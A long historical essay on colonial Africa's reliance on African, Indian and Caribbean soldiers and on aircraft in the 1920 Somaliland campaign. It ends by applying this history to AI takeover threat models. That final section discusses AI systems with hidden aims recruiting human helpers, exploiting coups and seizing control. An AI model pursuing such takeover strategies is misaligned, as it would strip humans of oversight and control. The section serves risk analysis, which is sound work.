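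Some people thought the cheapness of African soldiers was a danger. The Spectator (1901), a London weekly, described Black Africans as "the most tempting of recruits" and warned that Britain should "never be dependent upon" its non-European troops, in case they turned against it. For the same reason, Britain had kept a large force of white soldiers in India after the rebellion of 1857, and still had about 68,000 there in 1899. It never did the same in tropical Africa, where the government accepted the risk of relying on a few thousand African soldiers and a handful of officers, and kept its British battalions for places it cared about more.

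## Indian troops, Caribbean troops and aircraft as substitutes

European soldiers were the most expensive substitute for African ones. Britain could also borrow regiments from India, use the small Caribbean force it kept in West Africa and, by 1920, use aircraft. If Indian or Jamaican troops could replace African ones, conquest required soldiers who were cheaper than Europeans, but they didn't have to be African. Aircraft, if they could replace troops, would reduce the total number of soldiers required.

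### Indian soldiers in East and Central Africa

Around 1900 the Indian Army had roughly 150,000 Indian soldiers. In 1910 Britain's seven main tropical colonies had about 8,000 soldiers in total, so India could have garrisoned them with one in eighteen of its soldiers. Replacing all 52,000 men in the British, French, Belgian and Portuguese forces would have taken more than a third of the Indian Army.

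An Indian soldier serving in India cost 343 rupees a year, or about £23 at the exchange rate of the late 1890s. Overseas pay, sea passages and imported food would have raised that, but even at twice that amount he would have cost less than a soldier in the West African Frontier Force, who cost £60 or more a year with officers included.

Britain had used Indian troops in Africa well before the Scramble. In 1867–68 an expedition of about 13,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, marched to Magdala in Ethiopia, freed the emperor's European prisoners and left. Although Indian soldiers were cheap, the expedition cost nearly £9 million, because the army had to ship in tens of thousands of animals and build a railway and a port.

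The Indian contingents of the 1890s were much smaller. Harry Johnston, the first British commissioner in Nyasaland, began in 1891 with about 70 Indian soldiers, and Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company paid much of the cost. By the middle of the decade he had about 200 Sikhs and a larger number of African soldiers and police. With this force he defeated the Yao chiefs and the slave traders at the north end of Lake Nyasa. He trusted the Sikhs most, and they did work that Europeans might otherwise have done.

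In British East Africa (now Kenya), about 300 Punjabis made up roughly a third of the first regular regiment. The Mazrui, a leading Arab family on the coast, rebelled in 1895. Local forces could not catch their leader, and a battalion from Bombay ended the war the next year.

### The Uganda mutiny

In Uganda, Indian soldiers had to fight the African soldiers they were supposed to support. The garrison consisted mainly of Sudanese, many of whom Frederick Lugard had enlisted in 1891. FIBIS, a society for families with ancestors in British India, lists loneliness, poor food, poor pay and constant postings to remote places among their grievances. In September 1897, three companies refused to join another long expedition. They seized a fort on Lake Victoria and killed three British captives, including their own commander.

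The British were already fighting Mwanga, the king of Buganda, who had revolted that summer, and Kabalega of Bunyoro. Ugandans at Heart's *Kabalega's Resistance, Mwanga's Revolt* (2021) describes the three together as the most formidable opposition the British ever faced in Uganda, and says the outcome was in doubt for some months.

Britain asked India for troops. According to Trenchfighter, a website on military history, the 27th Bombay Light Infantry left Bombay on 3 December 1897 and reached Mombasa nine days later. But the railway inland was only about a hundred miles long, so the men had to walk most of the remaining 500 miles to the lake.

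Other troops had to hold Uganda in the meantime. Major James Macdonald, who led the expedition the Sudanese had refused to join, had only a few Europeans, about 18 Sikhs and some 300 Swahili, many with little training. Thousands of Ganda warriors helped him besiege the fort until the mutineers escaped in January. A column of troops already in East Africa badly defeated the mutineers in February, probably before most of the Bombay battalion had arrived.

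The Indians mattered more in the long pursuit that followed. *British East Africa 1897 99*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, says that the battalion fought for about a year, had 56 casualties and had the situation under control by January 1899. An 1899 newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, says that Macdonald commended officers of both the Bombay battalion and the two African regiments. Some mutineers held out longer in the north. An official report in The Gazette in 1902 describes their settlement, which had European-style houses, a sentry platform and a tall flagstaff, like a government station. The mutineers resisted fiercely and had far more ammunition than the attackers expected.

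The British kept using African soldiers after the mutiny. A newspaper quoted by FIBIS reported a plan to replace some of the Sudanese with men from East Africa and possibly India. Uganda received an Indian contingent of about 400 men, partly to guard against another mutiny. The contingent became a separate battalion of the King's African Rifles in 1902, and the government disbanded that battalion two years later. Indian troops had helped to save the protectorate, but they were too expensive to keep there once the danger had passed.

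### Who paid for the Indians

Indian taxpayers paid for some of these campaigns but not others. Alexopoulou and Frankema call the Indian Army an "implicit subsidy" and write that it served in Africa at Indian taxpayers' expense. But according to Hansard, Lord George Hamilton, the secretary of state for India, told the Commons in July 1899 that India bore none of the expense of a regiment in Mauritius or of volunteers from various regiments serving "the Uganda and other companies".

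For large expeditions, including those to Ethiopia and Egypt, London usually left India to go on paying Indian soldiers' ordinary wages. It did so again in 1896, when it sent about 2,500 of them to garrison Suakin, on the Red Sea, during the war in the Sudan. The Indian government protested, but Parliament overruled it. When Indian volunteers served in the small African forces, the colony paid them. India still subsidised these forces indirectly, since it had recruited and trained the men and maintained the army they came from.

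India had reasons besides money to be reluctant to send troops. When the Bombay battalion sailed, about 35,000 British and Indian soldiers were fighting in Tirah, on the north-west frontier. Higher pay in colonial service also drew experienced men away, and the Indian National Congress objected to spending Indian revenue on wars that had nothing to do with India.

London's objections to using Indian troops grew as African regiments improved. An Indian soldier needed a sea passage every few years, and often needed imported flour and butter, while a soldier from Nyasaland needed none of these. Exchange rates were a further risk. By early 1920, according to Jardine's history of the Somaliland war, the rupee had risen from 1s 4d to 2s 11d, more than doubling the sterling cost of anyone paid at Indian rates.

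### An army built by conquest

The Indian Army is the best evidence that Britain, at least, could have replaced its African soldiers, but Britain had that army only because it had already conquered India with Indian soldiers.

In 1857 the army in India had about 232,000 Indian soldiers and 45,000 British ones, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The 2nd Gurkhas at Delhi-1857* (2020). Most Indian troops in the Bengal army, the largest of its three parts, mutinied that year. The Madras and Bombay armies stayed loyal, as did about 30,000 men of the Bengal army. By these figures, some 127,000 Indian soldiers remained on the British side, nearly three for every British soldier, so Britain relied on Indian troops to put down the mutiny.

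The Sikhs in Johnston's force came from the Punjab, which Britain had annexed in 1849 after two wars in which most of its soldiers were Indian. Sikhs then helped Britain defeat the Bengal mutineers, and a generation later they fought the Yao. Britain could still have used Sikhs in Africa if it had been unable to recruit Africans, but it would have had no Indian Army if Europeans had been unable to recruit local soldiers for any of their conquests.

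Germany, Belgium and Portugal had no comparable reserve. France had Algerian tirailleurs, but they were also Africans. A general ban on enlisting Africans would therefore have strengthened Britain against its rivals and might have moved some borders in its favour.

### The West India Regiments

Britain's Caribbean soldiers were originally African too. The army founded the West India Regiments in 1795, and for the first twelve years it filled them largely by buying enslaved men, many straight from the slave ships. Later it enlisted Africans whom the navy had freed from captured slave ships.

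The West India Committee's *The 1st Battalion West India Regiment A Brief Historical Sketch* (2024), whose text dates from when the regiment still existed, describes recruiting companies in Sierra Leone and the Gambia. It explains that the army stopped recruiting Africans because it thought them unsuited to modern soldiering, and turned to men from Jamaica and Barbados. Around the same time, other British officers were competing to hire Hausa, so the army's judgment reflected its prejudices more than the recruits' abilities.

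For much of the nineteenth century the West India Regiments were Britain's main regular troops in West Africa. They garrisoned the coastal forts, held posts along Wolseley's road to Kumasi and fought a series of small wars in the Gambia and Sierra Leone. The National Army Museum dates their permanent base in Sierra Leone to the years after the Asante war of 1873–74. In 1888 the army merged the last two regiments into one with two battalions, which alternated between West Africa and the Caribbean. From 1897 the West African Frontier Force gradually took over the campaigning, and the West India battalion stationed in West Africa became mainly a garrison for Freetown.

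#### The belief in immunity

The army sent Caribbean soldiers to West Africa partly because it thought men of African descent were immune to the local diseases. According to a bioeconometrician, when these soldiers died, commanders tended to blame poor hygiene and failed to notice that Europeans were dying in the same pattern.

The belief that Caribbean troops could resist West African fevers probably came from misreading good evidence. The African troops who rarely died of fever in early nineteenth-century Sierra Leone had mostly grown up in Africa and gained resistance as children, which recruits from Barbados had not. As men born in the Caribbean replaced those born in Africa, the regiments lost much of the resistance that the army valued. A campaign on the Gold Coast in 1863–64 collapsed without a battle after disease struck the Caribbean troops camped by the Prah river. By the 1870s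 some army surgeons thought white soldiers would do better in West Africa.

*The White Man's Grave*, an article on West Africa's reputation between 1780 and 1850, slightly overstates its case in concluding that Europeans and Africans do not differ significantly in immunity "on racial grounds". Some inherited blood traits, such as the sickle-cell trait, partly protect against malaria and are more common among people of West African descent. But only a minority carry the sickle-cell trait, and these traits did not protect Caribbean battalions well enough for the army's purposes.

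The Caribbean troops were also too few to make much difference. Their two battalions had about 1,600 men, and only one was usually in West Africa. Ellis wanted six more battalions in 1885, and the islands might have supplied them, but the soldiers would still have needed sea passages and fallen ill. Hausa recruits had grown up in West Africa and cost less to move.

### Aircraft over Somaliland, 1920

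Aircraft came too late for most of the conquest. In 1911, an Italian pilot in Libya became the first to drop bombs from an aeroplane. But in 1920 Britain used aircraft to end one of the longest wars of the conquest, and supporters of air power claimed that a dozen machines had done the work of two divisions.

In 1899 Muhammad Abdullah Hassan, a Somali religious leader whom the British called the "Mad Mullah", declared a holy war against them. His followers, the Dervishes, also fought the Italians and the Ethiopians. Four expeditions against him between 1901 and 1905 cost just over £3 million, and about 400 British and more than 1,000 colonial soldiers died, according to Roe's *Air Power in British Somaliland, 1920*. The last expedition had 7,000 fighting troops. At Gumburu in 1903, the Dervishes wiped out a detachment of Sikhs and King's African Rifles. Hassan crossed the border whenever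 he was losing, and neither Indian nor African regulars could catch him.

The government later withdrew to the coast and gave rifles to friendly clans, which used them against old rivals, and thousands died. From 1914 a new Camel Corps, mostly Somali under British officers, drove the Dervishes out of the western half of the protectorate, though it had only about 500 men during the First World War.

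By 1919 Hassan still held the east from a chain of stone forts. Sir Henry Wilson, the head of the army, estimated that defeating him would take at least two divisions and several million pounds. Britain was short of money, and Sir Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force (RAF), offered to defeat him with aircraft and the troops already in the region. Lord Milner, the colonial secretary, later wrote that the government would never have approved the campaign if it had not placed its hopes in the airmen.

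#### The campaign

Group Captain Robert Gordon landed at Berbera, on the coast, in November 1919 and told people that his party was looking for oil. In late December a ship brought twelve de Havilland bombers, six of them spares, and most of his unit of about 220 men. By 20 January eight aircraft were ready at a forward airstrip a hundred miles away.

On 21 January six aircraft set off to bomb Hassan's camp at Medishe. Clouds hid the unmapped hills, and only one aircraft found the camp. Its first bomb killed Hassan's uncle and ten riflemen and singed Hassan's clothes. Four others bombed the fort at Jidali, and the sixth had engine trouble. The raids continued for two more days. On 24 January the pilots found the area almost deserted, and Gordon ended what he called the "semi-independent" part of the operation after four days.

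The forts fell to ground troops. About 700 men of the King's African Rifles attacked Baran, which no aircraft had bombed. They shelled it with mortars for two days, blew up part of a tower and stormed the gate. At Jidali the Camel Corps attacked after an air raid, but the defenders went on firing and singing, and the British commander broke off the attack. The garrison slipped away that night.

Hassan fled south towards Tale, his main fortress, whose walls were up to 14 feet thick. The Camel Corps covered 150 miles in 72 hours trying to get ahead of him. Aircraft attacked his baggage column from 100 feet, and on 4 February three of them bombed Tale but did little damage to the walls. Gordon ordered his pilots to stop all other bombing because they could not tell friendly Somalis from Dervishes.

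Somali irregulars took Tale. They included 1,500 men who had come with their clan leaders under one British officer and a Somali officer, Musa Farah. On the way to the fort they captured Hassan's main caravan, with 1,400 camels. On 9 February Hassan rode out with 70 or 80 horsemen, and the irregulars rushed the lightly held walls and captured most of the fort by evening. The Camel Corps chased the horsemen for three more days, and by the end it had only about 20 ponies that could still trot. It killed or captured most of Hassan's family, but he escaped into Ethiopia and died there of influenza that December.

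The campaign lasted 23 days. Three soldiers on the British side were killed, and the RAF had no casualties.

#### What the aircraft replaced

Governor Geoffrey Archer's despatch in The Gazette gives the strength of each ground unit. The figures below are rounded.

| Force | Men | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Tribal levy | 1,500 | Somali irregulars |
| Somaliland Camel Corps | 700 | Mostly Somali soldiers |
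| King's African Rifles | 700 | Soldiers from East and Central Africa |
| Illaloes (scouts) | 300 | Somali irregulars |
| 101st Grenadiers | 400 | Indian Army |
| Naval landing party | 100 | Britain |
| RAF unit | 220 | Britain |

More than four-fifths of these men were Africans. The table leaves out the drivers of about 5,000 transport camels, which Archer said he could not have collected without the help of Somali elders.

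Archer gave the RAF the main credit because its sudden attack had demoralised the Dervishes. Gordon, in his despatch in The Gazette, based his argument on the forts, noting that the defenders of Baran had held out almost to the last man, while the Dervishes had quickly abandoned Medishe and Jidali after the bombing.

Jardine (1923), in *The Mad Mullah of Somaliland*, disagreed with both. A former secretary to the local administration, he called it a dangerous legend that aircraft alone had won the war. Aircraft had bombed the fort at Galbaribur too, yet its garrison fought sailors until every defender was dead. He thought the Camel Corps and years of desertion had already broken the Dervishes, whose fighting strength fell from about 6,000 in 1913 to under 1,000 in 1919. The Dupuy Institute's *Chasing the Mad Mullah* (2016) agrees that it was mainly a ground campaign with air support.

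Jardine is more convincing about the forts, but he undervalues the surprise of the air attack. He himself doubted that Hassan would have stood and waited for the Camel Corps. The air attack scattered Hassan's force before the troops arrived, and when the army's portable radios later failed, aircraft carried messages so that widely separated columns could coordinate. Aircraft did little of the killing and took none of the forts, but without them the government would have had to send a large expedition.

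#### The price

Leo Amery, the junior colonial minister, told the Commons that the operation had cost £50,000. According to Hansard's *Class 5*, a debate on colonial spending, £36,000 of this was the extra cost of keeping the air unit in Somaliland instead of Egypt, and £14,000 was for the ground forces. Jardine estimates the cost at £83,000. Both figures are far below several million pounds.

The comparison overstates how much money the aircraft saved. Amery counted only extra spending, so he left out the cost of the aircraft and the men's normal pay. The Somali levy brought its own food, water and transport, and the government gave it only ammunition. Wilson's estimate was probably too high, because it covered railways, roads and bases for a long occupation, he was arguing against a rival service, and the enemy had fewer than 1,000 riflemen. The expeditions of 1901–05, which cost an average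 of about £750,000 each and faced a much stronger opponent, are a fairer comparison.

The low cost of using aircraft and local troops also let ministers begin the war without asking for the money first, as African soldiers had let Lugard do in Nigeria. Parliament learned of the war only after it had started, and one member complained that it might have become long and disastrous. Amery replied that success had depended on secrecy.

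Amery expected to save another £20,000 to £30,000 a year afterwards, partly by withdrawing the Indian detachment. He thought Somaliland would still need the Camel Corps to patrol the country, and its Somali soldiers stayed after the aircraft had gone back to Egypt.

In 1922 the air minister nevertheless cited Somaliland as evidence that aircraft could succeed where a considerable military expedition had failed, according to Hansard's *Captain Guest's Statement*. By then the government had decided to let the RAF take control of Iraq. Imperial forces had 33 infantry battalions there in 1921, according to Hansard's *Sir Samuel Hoare's Statement*. Nearly all the British and Indian battalions left over the next few years. The RAF stayed, with several thousand locally recruited levies and a new Iraqi army to hold the ground.

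## What writers on AI takeover infer from conquest with local allies

People who worry about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its will, also ask whether a conqueror needs local people's help or merely finds it convenient. Several of them argue that because small colonial forces won by recruiting local people, AI systems that wanted control would probably recruit people too, and might not need overwhelming power to succeed.

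### Kokotajlo's conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, did the most to develop the analogy. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) offers three counterexamples to the view that an AI system could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. For his final attack on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and the Spanish then ruled it for years through puppet Inca rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque had taken a string of ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannon. Kokotajlo calls Afonso's local allies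 "crucial to his success".

Kokotajlo thought better weapons were only part of the explanation. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guessed, as a self-described non-expert, that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed, which fits poorly with MacDonald's theory that conquest is easiest for invaders with long-standing local ties.

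Kokotajlo inferred that a modest edge might be enough for an AI system to take over too. He suggested imagining a war between two groups of people, one of them advised by AI systems that end up as the real rulers, rather than a war between humans and robots.

In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said, "Military takeover is a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and a beaten rival can become one of them. In the discussion, he said local allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army, and that Cortés sent similar forces against neighbouring empires as soon as he had beaten the Aztecs.

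Africa fits this picture in one respect, because France used West African tirailleurs to conquer Madagascar, and Britain used Sikhs from the Punjab, which it had conquered earlier, against the Yao. But Cortés's main allies, the Tlaxcalans, had their own rulers and quarrel with the Aztecs, so they were an allied army, like the Swazi who came over the mountain behind Sekhukhune's capital. The Spanish cases are therefore good evidence that allies mattered, but only weak evidence about enlisted soldiers.

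The three cases are also all successes. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo thought of perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties that had wandered around the Americas and starved, and pointed out that the Americas had no other empires of that size to attack. Africa has far more failures to study. Portugal, whose success under Afonso is one of Kokotajlo's examples, failed four times against the da Cruz family on the Zambezi even with local allies.

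Another commenter doubted that each conquest makes the next one easier. He expected each success to weaken the conqueror, because a newly conquered region ties down troops for about a generation and supplies few new ones. Kokotajlo replied that ruling territory has almost always brought in more than it cost, or empires would not have grown. The African evidence supports him on recruits but not on money, since Algeria tied down a huge French garrison, and Northern Nigeria and the Portuguese colonies depended partly on grants from Europe.

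### Africa in the argument

No well-known essay on AI takeover appears to discuss the tirailleurs, the askari or any other African colonial army. Writers who extend the analogy beyond the conquistadors mention the Scramble for Africa and the British settlement of Australia. They cite the Scramble as an example of strong states dividing up a weaker society's land, and don't discuss who did the fighting.

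The AI writer Matthew Barnett and other critics objected that smallpox and other imported diseases were responsible for much of the conquistadors' success. One critic added that Europeans had no such advantage in Africa and could not conquer it until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. He also pointed out that plague played no part in Afonso's success.

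The African evidence is mixed on this point. Disease killed the invaders in the tropics, and the conquest came late. But Europeans conquered Africa without epidemics on the scale of those in the Americas, so a conqueror can evidently win without them. By the time of the conquest, Europeans had much better rifles and faced rivals who might take the territory first.

A broader objection is that the analogy misidentifies the cause of conquest. On this view, Europeans invaded because they needed land and resources, and unintended disease did the worst damage. An AI system has no such needs and only the goals people give it, so the real danger is people using a powerful tool carelessly. The usual reply is that more computing power, more energy and protection from interference make almost any ambitious goal easier to reach, so a capable system might seek control even though it doesn't need land.

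Resource scarcity is a poor explanation of the Scramble, since governments often took territory mainly to keep a rival out. If the objection is right, AI systems are less likely to try to take over, but that doesn't settle whether they would need human helpers to do it.

### Would AI systems need people?

Some writers expect AI systems to rely on human allies, at least at first. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, set aside the question of motive and argued that AI systems without bodies could be a threat, partly because they could recruit human allies.

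Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, has tried to define when AI systems would stop depending on humans. In January 2026 she described a "self-sufficient" AI population. It would consist of AI systems and everything that sustains them, including robots, mines, chip factories and power plants, and it could keep making copies of itself if every human died. She thought this might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. AI systems that killed everyone before then would also destroy themselves. But she also thinks they could plausibly take control earlier, and keep it, "while still depending on humans for key physical tasks".

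Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks Cotra's forecast for AI self-sufficiency is much too early. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they disagree mainly about the physical work. Lee's median forecast is 50 years. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never comes.

Lee argues that a robot is of little use if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory. Machines may do 99 per cent of a job, but people must be on site to do the rest, even at a mine in Chile if it supplies something essential. Much of the knowledge is also unwritten. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

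Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, and that the software is improving fast. Companies have good reason to train AI on the unwritten skills that limit chip production, and a sufficiently general system could work out the rest by trial and error. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* provides some evidence for her view. The roboticist who designed the test had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Robots did both using only cameras, after training on many human demonstrations.

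General-purpose robots are improving in other ways too. Cotra points to Google DeepMind videos of robots coping with small disturbances around them. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly failed at controlling a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising a controller trained beforehand. Newer models were much better than older ones at adjusting their strategies.

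#### Soldiers and carriers

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee did not dispute it. She wants researchers to track how that number falls. If it dropped to thousands or hundreds, a small group of defectors or people acting under threat could be enough to support a takeover. Lee doubts the number will fall that far any time soon. He thinks an AI would still need tens of millions of workers even if it made every decision and directed them through earpieces.

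The human helpers discussed in this debate are mostly miners, repairers and technicians, who are closer to colonial carriers than to soldiers. German East Africa used about fourteen carriers for every askari, and a column of Europeans needed more carriers than a column of Africans. AI systems that used robot soldiers instead of human ones might likewise need more human labour for supply and repair, until machines could do that work too.

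In another 2026 post, on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures dependence by how far output would fall if everyone in a sector stopped work. In every major sector it would always have fallen by 100 per cent, because a tractor does nothing without a farmer. She calls the point at which machines can produce anything by themselves "adequacy". At "parity", losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and at "supremacy" output would rise if the people left. She expects armies to be fully automated when the whole chain that produces AI reaches supremacy.

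A general would require troops to be much more than adequate. Wolseley's march to Kumasi showed that European infantry could do most of the fighting in a tropical forest for a few weeks, but Britain still chose African soldiers to hold the country.

#### Replacing the personnel

The opposing view is that machines will remove the need for human supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. A leader who could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer have to win them over, and he could later replace his closest allies too. The paper assumes AI far more capable than today's. It notes that experts disagree about whether and when such AI will arrive, but many researchers and industry leaders find five or ten years plausible.

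Forethought's argument is about people who seize power, and only part of it applies to AI systems acting for themselves. If machines can do the work of soldiers and civil servants for a president, they could also do it for an AI system that controlled them. But an AI system with its own aims would lack a president's authority to order the replacement and budget to pay for it, so it would depend on people choosing to automate armies and governments for their own reasons. Competition between states might be enough to make them do so.

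Forethought considers a case that combines a human coup with an AI takeover. A coup leader might unknowingly rely on AI systems with hidden aims, and those systems might take power themselves after the coup succeeded. The human plotters would then be in the position of a conqueror's local allies. Spain broke its treaties with Cortés's allies but gave the Tlaxcalans a favoured status.

### From African soldiers to human helpers

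The inference that AI would need people because conquerors used local soldiers is sound only if the conquerors needed those soldiers. If African soldiers were merely the cheapest choice, an AI system would use people for as long as they were cheaper than machines. Matthew Butterick makes a related point in *Domination*, where he calls armies of humanoid robots economically irrational for an AI that has simpler and cheaper methods. His argument depends on price, so cheaper robots would weaken it.

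Britain and France could probably have paid to replace their African soldiers, though thousands of Europeans would have died each year, but Portugal would have struggled to do so. The substitutes were nearly always other people. Even in the 1920 Somaliland campaign, which used aircraft, ground troops captured the forts. An AI system has no population of its own to draw on, so Europe's ability to replace African soldiers is weak evidence that AI could replace humans.

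It is more useful to ask which of the reasons for enlisting Africans would apply to an AI:

- **Disease** would not apply directly, because machines don't catch malaria. But what made fever so costly was that units melted away far from their base, as the 9th South African Infantry did in East Africa. Robots that broke down every week would cause the same problem, and it would shrink as they became more reliable.
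- **Pay** applies for now. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which is more than many workers earn, and that mass production could bring this below $1. If so, people would lose their price advantage, as African soldiers never did.
- **Numbers** matter more for an AI than they did for Europe, which had millions of trained men and did not want to send them. Forethought thinks a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of an AI system by 2030, but copies without bodies cannot garrison a town.
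- **Local knowledge** applies only in part. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they would start with far more information than Cortés did. The unwritten knowledge that Lee describes is closer to what the Algerian horsemen knew about where a tribe took its herds in a dry spring.

Some of the political reasons for using local soldiers would not apply to an AI system, which would have no parliament to ask for money and no voters to object to casualties. Rivalry might still give it a reason to use people. Some writers suggest that competing AI systems might act early, with human help, for fear that a rival would act first, much as Cortés did not want to leave Mexico to another Spaniard. Similarly, French officers on the upper Niger used the African companies they already had instead of waiting for battalions from France.

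Recruiting people also keeps them from joining the other side, whatever they cost. Some French officers in Algeria thought this was the only real reason to call out the *goums*.

The answer matters most for what people could achieve by refusing to help. If AI systems needed human help, a general refusal could stop a takeover, but if people were only the cheaper option, it would make a takeover slower and more expensive. Lee hopes that people would not tolerate taking orders from an AI through an earpiece. But African soldiers did not have to want European rule to serve it. Some enlisted for the pay, some had been bought as slaves, and some went because a chief sent them. The Nguni states of Nyasaland did want to keep the British out, but each fought them alone.
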